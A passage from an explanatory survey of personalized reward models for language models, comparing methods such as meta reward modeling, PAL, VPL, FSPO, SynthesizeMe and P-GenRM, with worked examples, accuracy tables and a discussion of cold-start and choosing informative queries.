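Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learn the starting point from data. Their method, meta reward modeling, keeps the weighted sum of shared features but gives everyone the same initial weights w_0. A new user's weights come from one or a few small corrections:

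w_u = w_0 − α∇L_u(w_0)

L_u is the Bradley–Terry loss on the user's own comparisons, ∇L_u(w_0) is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and α sets the step size.

Suppose typical users like both features, with w_0 = (0.5, 0.5). At these weights, Marek's two choices give a gradient of (−0.77, 0.23). One step with α = 0.5 moves his weights to (0.88, 0.38). The predicted probability that he prefers a response is then 71% if it is better only on brevity and 59% if it is better only on warmth. His choices contained no net evidence about warmth, and the prediction stays closer to what other people like.

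Training applies this correction to each training user, using 10% of the user's comparisons to take the step and the other 90% to measure the loss afterward. It then adjusts w_0 and the features to reduce that loss. Training multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold near the middle of the losses, so users whom the model still predicts badly count for more. With the published setting of γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.73 for a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold and 0.27 for one whose loss is 0.5 below it.

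For new PRISM users, Cai and colleagues report an accuracy of 65.2%, against 64.2% for a global model. Their method used newer embeddings in that run than most of the methods they compared it with, and its accuracy with the older embeddings was 64.9%. Dropping the rehearsal lowered that 64.9% to 63.1%, and dropping the extra emphasis on badly predicted users lowered it to 64.5%. Using more than two features brought no noticeable gain. The method suits people who differ moderately from a common pattern, because a few small steps cannot move the fit far from w_0.

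Accuracy also varies widely around the average. Among the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users, it was 38%, well below guessing. This is partly a selection effect, because people with only a few test pairs sometimes score badly by chance, and the lowest tenth tends to include them. The extra emphasis was meant to help these users, but it raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

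### Choosing the features in advance

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, avoid training altogether. They start from a list of 41 attributes, such as "concise", "emotional" and "old-fashioned", and use a small language model to measure how strongly a response shows each one. The model computes the log-probability of the response twice, once after the instruction "You are an AI assistant" and once after the same instruction with the attribute added:

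φ_i(x, y) = log π(y | x, instruction with attribute i) − log π(y | x, plain instruction)

A response gets a positive emotion score if it becomes more probable when the model is told to be emotional. To fit a user, the method adds up the chosen-minus-rejected score differences across all their comparisons and scales the total to length 1. Marek's differences add up to (2, 0), so his weights would be (1, 0). To include a new choice, the method only has to add its difference to the running total and rescale. But scaling discards the size of the total, so two choices and two hundred choices pointing the same way produce identical weights. In logistic regression with a prior, the weights grow as evidence accumulates.

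The system can also use the weights to steer the large model's writing directly. For each possible next token, it measures how much each attribute instruction changes the small model's score. It multiplies each change by that attribute's weight and adds the results to the large model's raw score. Kim and colleagues use the seven attributes with the largest weights. On simulated personas with 100 comparisons each, automated judges preferred the steered responses to unsteered ones 61% to 63% of the time.

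There is less evidence from real people. Kim and colleagues tested predictions for the six PRISM participants with more than 50 comparisons each. For one of them, the method reached 70% accuracy from 50 examples. Ordinary reward models trained only on one participant's choices performed close to chance, so they are an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with a global model would have shown how much of the accuracy came from the person's own taste and how much from attributes that nearly everybody likes.

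Named attributes have the advantage that people can read them. One PRISM participant who used language models only for language learning got a high score for "concise" and low scores for "old-fashioned" and "proverb". These scores fit that purpose, but it is easy to explain a single case after seeing the result.

### Ideal points instead of weights

A fixed weight on brevity implies that shorter is always better, down to a one-word response, so it can't describe someone who wants about 100 words. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. This model makes the distance assumption behind Marek's ideal length, that people share a sense of which responses are alike but differ in where their ideal is.

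PAL makes two changes. A neural network learns the space from everyone's choices instead of having it given, and the model does not place each ideal freely. It learns K prototypes, and each user's ideal is a mixture of them:

a_u = w_u1 · p_1 + … + w_uK · p_K, with weights of zero or more that add up to one

All users share the network and the prototypes p_1 to p_K, but each user has their own K mixing weights. For a new user, the system fits only these weights.

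The difference from a weighted sum is smaller than it looks. If Marek's ideal length is t and a response of length ℓ scores −(ℓ − t)², then the score difference between two responses is

−(ℓ_1² − ℓ_2²) + 2t(ℓ_1 − ℓ_2)

The first part is the same for everyone, and the second is a personal weight, 2t, multiplied by a difference in length. So an ideal-point model on one scale is a weighted sum with one extra feature, the squared length, which has the same weight for everyone. A neural network could also learn "close to 100 words" as an ordinary feature. In a second version of PAL, the ideal depends on the prompt and the score is an inner product. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of the weighted sum.

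On the TL;DR choices that Li and colleagues had relabeled by summary length, PAL correctly predicted 92.8% of choices for training users and 91.6% for new users with ten comparisons each. The task suited the model very well, because it had two prototypes and the data had two kinds of users. On a dataset of real choices between generated images, Chen and colleagues found that PAL beat the best earlier model even with a single prototype, which gives all users the same ideal. They suspect that the rubrics given to annotators in such datasets make their judgments uniform. If so, much of PAL's advantage on that dataset does not come from personalization.

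### Hidden user vectors

Two methods from 2024 came before most of these designs and did not require a weighted sum. One is personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback (P-RLHF), by Li and colleagues, who also proved the majority-voting result. It learns a vector for each user, feeds it to a shared language model along with the prompt, and trains both the vector and the model with a version of direct preference optimization. What the vector can express depends on the network that processes it. One variant gives every training user a separate vector, while another assumes that users fall into clusters.

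Chen and colleagues ran P-RLHF on the same length-based TL;DR choices. It predicted 91.0% of choices for training users but only 55.3% for new ones, the same as a model with no personalization. P-RLHF treats all new users alike, so it could not use the ten comparisons from which PAL learned each new user's preference. The result is a good reason to include a procedure for adding new users, but it doesn't provide a good basis for judging which representation of a person is better.

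Variational preference learning, or VPL, does have such a procedure. An encoder, which is a neural network shared by all users, reads a person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector z. A second shared network then scores responses given z:

r_u(x, y) = R(e(x, y), z), with z drawn from the encoder's distribution for user u

Here e(x, y) is an embedding of the prompt and response. During training, the system samples z from the distribution, so the second network learns sensible scores for the whole range of vectors, not only those of the training users. A new user requires no fitting, only one pass through the encoder. VPL assumes little about how people differ, but it relies on the training users having made choices similar enough to the new user's for the encoder to interpret them.

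In practice the encoder makes little use of additional choices. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on simulated users, VPL scored 78% after five answers and 80% after both ten and twenty, while PReF went from 77% to 83% and then 85%. Bose and colleagues observed that VPL's hidden vectors barely changed as they supplied more examples. Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness to posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly the same distribution to every user and the scores stop depending on z. VPL's developers tested it only on new pairs from users it had been trained on. Barreto and colleagues cite VPL's reported accuracy of 61.5% on one dataset, and got 61.6% with reward features under conditions as similar as they could make them.

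### Keeping the uncertainty about a user

The best-fitting weights don't show how much evidence supports them. Marek's brevity weight of 0.67 had a standard deviation of 0.83. When one response is three units briefer than the other, the best fit alone gives an 88% chance that Marek will choose it, but averaging over all the plausible weights gives about 75%.

Variational reward factorization, which Lee and colleagues published in April 2026, combines the weighted sum with an encoder like VPL's. The encoder turns each of the user's comparisons i into a Gaussian with mean μ_i and variance σ_i², and the method multiplies these together:

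μ_u = Σ(μ_i/σ_i²) / Σ(1/σ_i²) and σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1/σ_i²)

More informative comparisons therefore get more weight. On a single dimension, if one comparison gives an estimate of 2 with variance 1 and another gives 0 with variance 4, the user's distribution has mean 1.6 and variance 0.8. With this formula, the variance shrinks with every comparison, even when the comparisons conflict.

Each shared feature also has a Gaussian in the same space. The method measures the distance from the user's distribution to each one, counting differences in both mean and spread. It then converts the distances into weights that sum to one, with the largest weight on the nearest feature. This assumes that people lie near or between a limited number of common tastes, so the method can draw on those tastes when a user has made few comparisons.

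There is a further adjustment for pairs on which the features disagree. If Δ_k is the chosen-minus-rejected difference on feature k, the method computes the weighted mean m and weighted variance v of these differences and predicts

P = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

For example, suppose a user puts half the weight on each of two features, and two responses differ by 3 on one feature and −1 on the other. The mean difference is 1 and the variance is 4, so the adjusted prediction is 65%, compared with 73% from the ordinary formula. The adjustment pulls predictions toward 50% but never changes which response ranks higher, so it can affect accuracy only through its role in training.

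The variance v measures how much the features disagree, not how little is known about the user. If all of a user's weight falls on one feature, v is 0 even when the user has made only one comparison. The method uses the spread of the user's own distribution only to compute the distances that set the weights. It therefore keeps only part of the uncertainty in Marek's example.

In most of the tests by Lee and colleagues, its predicted probabilities were nevertheless closer to actual frequencies than a global model's. On PRISM, the average gap was 2.7 percentage points, against 8.4 for the global model. In one of the two TL;DR settings it was slightly larger, at 12.2 against 11.6. They did not compare these probabilities with those of other personalized models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from handling uncertainty and how much from personalization in general. The advantage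 in speed is clearer. Computing a new user's weights takes 0.6 milliseconds after the language model has processed the comparisons, against 83 to 114 milliseconds for PAL, LoRe and PReF.

### The developers' results side by side

Three of the teams measured accuracy on PRISM for users outside the training set, and each reran some of the older methods for comparison.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
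|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 61.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| Meta reward modeling | – | 65.2% | – |
| Variational reward factorization | – | – | 61.6% |

LoRe beats a global model by ten points only in the paper that introduced it. Cai and colleagues split PRISM in much the same way and used embeddings from the same family of reward models, but in their test LoRe scored below the global model. Lee and colleagues, who trained a much smaller language model, also found that LoRe scored below the global model. Neither team explains the discrepancy. Apart from LoRe's original result, no method in the table beats the global model in its column by more than 1.4 points, and several score below it. Each team's own method also scores highest in that team's column, which is common when developers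 tune the competing methods themselves.

Results differ greatly for simulated users. On the most varied version of PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues report 95.1% for new users with their method and 90.5% with a global model. Simulated users choose consistently and by properties that the features can capture. PRISM's participants gave few comparisons, mostly between similar responses, and may not choose by weighted sums.

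### Users outside the span of the features

The span of a set of features is the collection of reward functions that some choice of weights can produce. Suppose Marek cares about whether a response cites sources, which neither brevity nor warmth measures. When two responses are equally brief and warm, their difference is (0, 0), and the model predicts 50% whatever his weights are, even if he has picked the sourced response a thousand times. If sourced responses also tend to be longer, the fit will give him a negative weight on brevity. That weight helps predict his choices when the sourced response is the longer one, but it makes the model underrate short responses with sources.

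Methods whose weights must be nonnegative and add up to one can represent only mixtures of the learned types, a region called the convex hull, which is smaller than the span. Ana's liking for length requires a negative weight, so it lies within the span of brevity and warmth but outside their convex hull. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to new users outside the hull of its prototypes. The same applies to LoRe and to variational reward factorization, which will assign even a very unusual person to some mixture of common tastes. The weights don't show when this happens. One sign would be accuracy on held-out choices that stays near 50% as comparisons accumulate, though a person who chooses at random would produce the same pattern.

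Some experiments indicate how much coverage matters. Accuracy fell when Kim and colleagues replaced their 41 attributes with five from an existing dataset (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity). Shortening their own list worsened predictions somewhat more for the PRISM participants than for simulated personas, which suggests that real tastes need more dimensions. Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for users, learned features from all but one, and then fitted weights to the one left out. Reward features matched or beat a global model in most cases. But those reward models all derive from averaged human judgments and tend to agree with one another, so the one left out is unlikely to lie far outside the span of the learned features.

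New features can widen the span. In Drift, someone only has to think of another attribute and add it to the list. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can add hand-built features, such as one for factual accuracy, alongside the learned ones. Chen and colleagues leave continually learning new prototypes to future work. Dropping the shared features and training a full reward model on one person's choices removes the restriction to a common span, but in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, this took about 25 times as many choices to reach the same performance.

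## Can a language model learn a user's preferences by reading past choices?

A developer can put a person's past comparisons into the language model's input as text, instead of fitting user weights, and let the model infer what the comparisons have in common. This is called in-context learning. The model's own weights are the same for every user, and only the input differs.

For Marek, the input would list a few earlier prompts, each with the two responses he saw and a label showing which one he chose. The new prompt comes next. The developer can ask the model to write a response that suits him or to predict which of two responses he would pick. The developer doesn't have to define features, and the model can use a new choice as soon as the system adds it to the input. Rezk and colleagues found that in-context learning beat reward-guided methods, as a later section explains.

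Reading a user's past choices only modestly improves a model's predictions of that user's other choices. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a test, PersonalRewardBench, from the choices of 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' responses. The team kept only prompts on which reasonable people might want different things and dropped pairs on which five language models all agreed, so the remaining pairs are unusually hard to predict. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that adding past comparisons to the input raised a small Llama model's accuracy by about two points on the Chatbot Arena part and four on the PRISM part.

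### Whether the model uses the labels

If a model has learned a user's taste from past choices, swapping every "chosen" and "rejected" label should make it predict for someone with the opposite taste. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, on reward models trained to read past comparisons. Of the predictions that had been correct, 86% stayed the same after the swap. Some should stay the same, because nearly everyone prefers the same response in some pairs. But on one dataset, training accuracy was 48% without the past comparisons and 97% with them, so the model can't have relied on general quality there. The models were using the comparisons, but which response the user had chosen had little effect on their predictions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on other cues, such as the topics a user had asked about.

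Their remedy writes each comparison into a small part of the network, a matrix W that starts out the same for all users:

W ← W + η · v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are lists of numbers that the network computes for the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η is the step size. For a new response with numbers k, the update adds v multiplied by η(k⁺ − k⁻)·k. This addition points toward high reward if the new response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one, and swapping the labels reverses its direction. Wang and colleagues report accuracy up to 5.85 points above earlier methods. The update closely resembles the running total of differences in Drift, so the remedy partly returns to fitting.

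*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) keeps the network fixed but replaces the text with numbers. Each past comparison becomes one column containing a label for the choice and the difference between the two responses' features. The last column holds the new pair's feature difference without a label, and the network predicts the label. Because each label shares a column with its responses' features, it can't get separated from them as it could in a long text.

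### Choosing which comparisons to show

A long log of past choices may not fit in the input, so a system can retrieve the most relevant part. It usually computes an embedding of each prompt and inserts the few past comparisons whose prompts are closest to the new one. If Marek asks about a bad back, the input then includes his choices on other medical questions, which helps if he likes short answers about gifts but long ones about his health. But a comparison on the same topic may reveal little about his preferences if its two responses were nearly alike.

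A system can also select comparisons by how well they help predict the person's other choices, as Ryan and colleagues do in SynthesizeMe (described below). Zhang, Lin and colleagues draw three past comparisons at random for the input. They use relevance only when sorting users into groups, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the current prompt and the group's typical preferences.

### Training a model to learn from a few choices

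Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, train a model specifically to read a user's past choices. They treat reward modeling as meta-learning, in which a model trains on many small tasks, here one per user, so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Each training step puts four or eight of a user's comparisons into the input and adjusts the model to favor the response that the same user chose in another comparison. The next time that user comes up, the procedure draws a different set. After training, a new user only has to supply comparisons.

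The loss for each held-out comparison is

(h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the log-ratio difference from direct preference optimization, before multiplication by β, computed with the user's comparisons in the input. Direct preference optimization always rewards a larger gap between the two responses, whereas this loss aims for a fixed one. With β = 0.1, the target is h = 5.

This kind of training needs many users with many choices each. Singh and colleagues found no suitable public dataset, so they used language models to generate more than a million choices. Their largest set of synthetic users has 1,500 written personas, 30 for each combination of age group, gender and region. A language model chooses between responses for each persona.

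The synthetic data needed varied responses and consistent choices. For variety, a model first lists several viewpoints on a question and then writes a response from each. One answer about a weekend in San Francisco recommends museums, and another recommends a hike. This and using several models lowered the average similarity between responses to the same question from 0.94 to 0.71, where 1 means identical. Consistency was harder, because a short persona leaves many choices open. The same synthetic user might prefer a vegan cake recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in another. When a persona doesn't settle a choice, the procedure picks a response at random and adds a sentence to the persona that justifies the pick. Repeated choices by the same persona went from about as unpredictable as a coin weighted 66–34 to about as unpredictable as one weighted 97–3, but real users have no such procedure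 to make their choices consistent.

GPT-4o, which could see each persona, then judged responses to new questions for users who had not been in the training data. These are the win rates against the original model, which knew nothing about the user:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Comparisons in the input, no extra training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Preference training with no user information | 72.4% |
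| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written user description | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true persona | 90.9% |

Preference training with no user information accounts for 22 of the 33 points by which FSPO exceeds 50%. In the study with real people, 50 participants each made nine choices and then compared responses to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's responses to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the same synthetic data 72% of the time. Singh and colleagues matched the responses for length, formatting and number of viewpoints, which rules out some obvious explanations. But they didn't include the preference-trained model without user information, so we can't tell how much of the 68% came from using the participant's earlier choices.

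They also report 82.8% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a model without user information. No method in the earlier PRISM table exceeded 71%. They don't describe how they divided each person's pairs between the input and the test. This matters with PRISM because, if some pairs from a turn are in the input, a model can infer others from the same turn without modeling the person's taste. For example, if the input shows that the person preferred A to B and B to C, the model can infer that they preferred A to C.

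### Writing a description of the user

The version of FSPO with the 90.3% win rate adds a step in which the model writes a description of the user from the comparisons. The model then answers with both the description and the comparisons in its input. To train this step, Singh and colleagues reward descriptions that are close to the true persona, which they can do only because synthetic users have one.

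One example from Singh and colleagues shows how loosely a generated description can match the true persona. The persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who values long-term financial security and likes dark humor. The description is of a thoughtful nature lover who puts personal development ahead of technology and material wealth. Singh and colleagues consider this a good qualitative match, but it misses the travel and the blog, and its remark about material wealth is hard to reconcile with the interest in financial security. When this user asks about volunteering, the model recommends community gardens and conservation work, which would suit many people.

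In SynthesizeMe, a language model reads a past pair of responses, explains which one the user might prefer, and guesses the user's choice. The method discards every explanation that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts a few of the user's other choices. The model writes a persona from these explanations. The method then runs ten more rounds, with the persona in the input, to find the most useful past comparisons. The final prompt contains the persona and those comparisons.

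The check is weak for people with short histories. The median Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark has seven comparisons, and SynthesizeMe reserves about a fifth of them, or one or two, for checking. Suppose it reserves two and the explanations are useless, so that each prediction is an independent coin flip. Each set of explanations then has a 25% chance of getting both choices right, and the chance that at least one of ten sets does so is 94%.

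In tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the comparisons were more useful than the persona. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 56.7% with no user information, 53.7% with only the persona, and 62.0% with the selected comparisons, whether or not the persona was included. The persona helped a smaller model more, at least on Chatbot Arena. A global reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data reached 71.5%, and adding SynthesizeMe's prompts raised that to 72.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

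Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with PRISM participants' own one- or two-sentence descriptions of what they most wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini rated 56% of the 70-billion-parameter model's personas a strong match for the right person's description. When the researchers paired personas with random participants, it still rated about 47% a strong match. The personas contain some information about the individual, but much of their content would fit almost anyone.

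### One history, two summaries

Suppose Marek has made three choices:

- On the necklace question, he chose the 53-word paragraph over the 356-word numbered list.
- On removing a wine stain, he chose two sentences over a list of eight steps.
- On a book for a train journey, he chose a short paragraph about one novel over ten bullet points.

One summary might be "Marek is busy and wants short answers." Another might be "Marek likes ordinary prose and dislikes lists." Both explain all three choices. Suppose he now asks how to prepare for a job interview and is shown response X, a 40-word bulleted list, and response Y, 200 words of ordinary prose. The first summary predicts that he will choose X, and the second predicts that he will choose Y.

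Checking the summaries against a fourth past choice helps only if that choice separates length from format. If it is another short paragraph against a long list, both summaries predict it correctly. Fitted weights handle this case better. Marek's choices were always both shorter and in prose, so a model with brevity and prose as features, measured on the same scale, would weight them equally. Response X is better on one and worse on the other by the same amount, so the model would predict 50%. A written summary that gives only one reason leaves out this uncertainty.

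### From a summary to a score

For each new prompt, P-GenRM takes the prompt, the candidate responses and three past comparisons as input. It writes a short summary of what the user seems to want in this situation, turns that summary into a rubric of weighted criteria, and scores each response.

In one published example, the same PRISM participant gets different rubrics for two questions. The rubric for a music recommendation request gives helpfulness 30 points out of 100, factual accuracy 20 and creativity 10. The rubric for a question about moral responsibility omits creativity and gives openness to philosophical discussion 15. This flexibility is the main advantage over a fixed persona. But the rubric doesn't always match the stated reasons. According to the second analysis, the user cares more about values on ethical topics, yet values and tone get only 5 points. The input also included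 the participant's own stated wishes, so not everything in the analysis came from choices.

Training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, filtered for quality. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

R = 0.5 · PR + 1.0 · OR

PR is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation covers the user's known criteria. OR is 1 if the response the user chose gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. An evaluation that picks the right response earns 1 even if it covers none of the criteria, but one that covers them all and picks the wrong response earns 0.5. The last stage uses only OR and gradually adds harder pairs. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 66.8% with imitation alone and 72.7% with all three stages.

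When predicting, P-GenRM can write several evaluations and average their scores. Marek's interview question shows why that could help. Suppose X scores 9 for brevity and 3 for conversational style, and Y scores 4 and 8. A rubric based on the first summary, which weights brevity at 70% and style at 30%, gives X 7.2 and Y 5.2. One based on the second summary, with the weights reversed, gives X 4.8 and Y 6.8. Each rubric clearly favors one response, but averaging them gives both responses 6.0, which fairly reflects the evidence. But if the model writes "wants short answers" nine times out of ten because that preference is common, the average will favor X for reasons unrelated to Marek.

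The method also borrows from similar users. It sorts users into 50 groups by the embeddings of their written preferences, finds the n most similar users in the person's group, and scores each response as they might:

score = (average over m evaluations for this user) + (average over n similar users)

The similar users therefore count for half the total, however many there are. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran all the methods below on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model:

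| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Past comparisons in the input | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Fine-tuned global reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Global reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 evaluations | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 evaluations and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

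P-GenRM is the only method here that beats the global reward model on both datasets by more than the reported error. Most of the further improvement comes from averaging. Including similar users saves some computation, since 24 evaluations do as well as 32, but it adds less than half a point of accuracy. With eight similar users and no evaluations for the person, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%, below the global model. Using sixteen similar users also gave worse results than using eight.

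### Users assembled from strangers' comments

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes AlignX, the largest training set of this kind. AlignX has 1.3 million examples, mostly from Reddit. A language model rates comments on 90 dimensions, from agreeableness to an interest in camping. The procedure takes two contrasting comments on one post and labels one as preferred. It then searches for 16 other pairs of comments that differ in similar ways, and treats them all as one user's choices. The comments are real, but many people wrote them, and nobody made the choices.

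Li, Guan and colleagues trained two versions of a model on this data. One reads the comparisons directly. The other first converts them into a list of likes and dislikes on the 90 dimensions, such as "Concise communication style", and reads only the list. On their test set, with four comparisons per user, the two versions reached 58.5% and 59.7% accuracy, while untrained models were at about 50%. Accuracy rose to 91.4% when the first version read a written description of the user instead. But a language model had written that description from the test pair and its preferred response, so the description contained much of the answer.

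The second version also reached 91.4% when it received the correct list of likes and dislikes. Li, Guan and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is inferring preferences, not acting on them. Since the correct list also came from the test pair, 91.4% is probably higher than a system could reach from any real history of choices. Their check of the inferred lists is better evidence, because only 36% of the inferred likes and 42% of the inferred dislikes were in the correct list. The system found most of the real likes and dislikes, but it also inferred preferences from choices that showed none.

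Training made the predictions depend more on the labels. When all the past choices were reversed, the two trained versions reversed 37% and 51% of their predictions on the AlignX test, compared with 3% to 8% for untrained models. When the synthetic training set grew from 92,000 examples to 1.3 million, the version that reads comparisons directly did better on AlignX's own test, but its score on PRISM fell from 76.7% to 68.2%. It seems to have learned habits of the assembled users that real people don't share. Even the PRISM scores may be too high, because the input included all of a participant's other pairs, some of which may have come from the same turn as the test pair.

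### Correcting a summary

Unlike a list of weights, a written summary is something the user can read and correct. If Marek sees "wants short answers", he can change it to "no lists, please" and settle what his three choices left open. People's own words seem to help with prediction. On a sample of PRISM, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that o3 predicted 62.4% of choices with no user information, 64.0% after inferring a persona, and 64.2% when given the participant's stated wishes for how the AI should behave. It reached 66.2% with the persona, the stated wishes and the participant's ratings of what matters in a response.

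None of FSPO, SynthesizeMe, P-GenRM and AlignX reports a test in which users corrected their summaries. Corrections also depend on people noticing what is wrong. Marek would probably object to "loves long lists", but he might well approve "values clear and accurate answers", which is true of nearly everyone and doesn't help to choose between X and Y.

Editing the summary doesn't fix the examples included with it in the input. A language model's answer can change with the choice of examples and the order of the text, whereas logistic regression uses every comparison and gives the same result in any order. Singh and colleagues showed each pair to their automated judge in both orders and discarded the pairs on which its choice changed. In their tests on synthetic users, they also averaged over several sets of examples per user. Averaging gives a fairer estimate of average performance, but it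 doesn't show how much one person's result varies from set to set.

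## How many comparisons does a new user have to give?

A new user has no past choices for the system to learn from, which researchers call the cold-start problem. Estimates of how many comparisons the user must give to overcome it range from five to several thousand, depending mostly on what the method has already learned from other people.

### Starting from the average

A system can start with the typical person's weights for a new user, as meta reward modeling does. Each choice then moves the estimate only a limited distance from the average. Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage.

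Suppose brevity is the only feature and its average weight is 1, so that a typical person picks the response that is one unit briefer 73% of the time. Ana picks the longer one four times in five. The system starts her at the average, with a Gaussian prior of mean 1 and variance v. After n comparisons, in b of which she picked the briefer response, her best-fitting weight λ satisfies

n · σ(λ) − b = (1 − λ)/v

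The left side is the number of brief picks the model expects minus the number she made. The right side is the prior's pull back toward the average. With v = 1, the predictions are:

| Comparisons | Times Ana picked the longer response | Predicted chance that she picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27% |
| 5 | 4 | 56% |
| 10 | 8 | 64% |
| 20 | 16 | 71% |
| 100 | 80 | 78% |

If a user would actually make a particular choice 80% of the time, the prediction after five comparisons is still closer to 50% than to 80%. For a typical user, the prediction would have been right before the first comparison. Having little data therefore makes predictions worse for people with unusual tastes.

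The number of choices a user with a rare taste has to give depends on v, which measures how much people differ. If Ana picked the longer response every time, the prediction would reach 50% after 2/v choices, which is two when v = 1 and eight when v = 1/4. Slower learning is reasonable in a population of similar people, where a few unexpected choices are more likely to be chance than a rare taste, but it serves a person who does have the rare taste badly.

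### Fewer unknowns

Shared features reduce how much has to be learned about each person. LoRe, for example, starts from embeddings with 4,096 numbers per response. Giving Ana her own weight on each number would require estimating 4,096 weights, but with six shared features she needs only six.

A rough calculation shows what that does to the number of comparisons. In logistic regression, this matrix measures how much is known about a user's weights:

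H = βI + Σ σ′(λ·z_s) z_s z_sᵀ

Here z_s is the difference in features between the two responses in comparison s, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which never exceeds 1/4. The term βI is the prior's contribution, with β = 1 for a prior variance of 1. The larger H is in a given direction, the less uncertainty remains about the weights in it. If every difference has length 1, each comparison adds at most 1/4 to H, summed across all directions. Halving the prior's variance in each of J directions requires adding 1 in each, which takes at least 4J comparisons, or 24 for six features and 16,384 for 4,096.

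Both figures would be lower if the paired responses differed more, and predictions can become useful well before the variance has halved. But the calculation shows why Shenfeld and colleagues consider a separate model for each user infeasible. They estimate that it would typically need thousands of comparisons per person.

Pooling comparisons from similar people, so that each person has to give fewer, is an older idea. In *Clustering and Inference from Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) assumed that users come in a few types and that users of the same type have similar preferences over a fixed list of items. Their algorithm summarizes each user's wins and losses for every item, groups users with similar summaries, and fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to each group. If there are at least as many users as items and the types are equally common, the number of comparisons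 needed per user grows with the square of the number of types, but only logarithmically with the number of items. Ranking n items from one person's comparisons alone would take at least n − 1 comparisons. PAL loosens the assumption by letting each person be a mixture of types, or prototypes. Chen and colleagues prove a bound for PAL on the number of comparisons a new user needs, which grows with the number of prototypes, not with the dimension of the learned space.

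Somebody still has to supply the data for the shared features. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its loss over the whole population. With m people making n choices each, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variance of the loss within one person's choices, and B is the variance of the average loss between people. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. A thousand choices from a thousand people give a bound of 0.02. A thousand choices from 20 people give 0.150, and unlimited choices from those 20 would lower it only to 0.148. For a fixed number of choices, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different person. The bound doesn't determine how many choices a new user must make, but it does mean that many choices from a few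 people are a poor basis for serving people outside that group.

### Choosing informative questions

A system that can decide which pairs to show needs fewer answers. PReF looks for the pair whose predicted score difference could be most wrong, given all the weights that are still plausible. Finding it exactly would mean searching every plausible set of weights, so Shenfeld and colleagues use an approximation based on H. The system picks the pair whose feature difference z has the largest value of

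√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Suppose a new user has compared four pairs that differ by one unit in brevity and not at all in warmth, and picked the briefer response twice. The estimated weights are zero, so each comparison has added the full 1/4 to H in the brevity direction, raising it from 1 to 2, while H in the warmth direction is still 1. Another question about brevity would have an uncertainty of 0.71 and a question about warmth would have an uncertainty of 1, so the system asks about warmth. The system can also have the language model try to write two responses that differ along the most uncertain direction.

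In tests, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. Most of the improvement came in the first ten answers, as the earlier comparison with VPL showed. Five answers were enough to beat a reward model with no personalization.

Participants in PRISM wrote instructions for how they wanted a model to behave. Responses generated with those instructions beat unpersonalized responses 61.9% of the time, while PReF's beat unpersonalized responses 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. However, language models supplied many of the preferences in this version of PRISM and judged the results, so the 67% from the test with volunteers is probably a better guide to real users.

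The rule can choose a question whose answer is already predictable, because it measures uncertainty about the score difference rather than about the answer. If Marek's weight on brevity is clearly between 4 and 6, a question about brevity can still rank as the most uncertain, even though he would pick the briefer response at least 98% of the time and his answer would reveal almost nothing.

### Narrowing a fixed pool of responses

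If the aim is to find one good response instead of learning a person's general taste, the system can stop much sooner. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, introduce a method of this kind called UserAlign. For a question such as what to cook for dinner, the language model first writes a pool of 20 suggestions. UserAlign then repeats three steps:

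1. It takes the suggestion that scores highest under the best-fitting weights.
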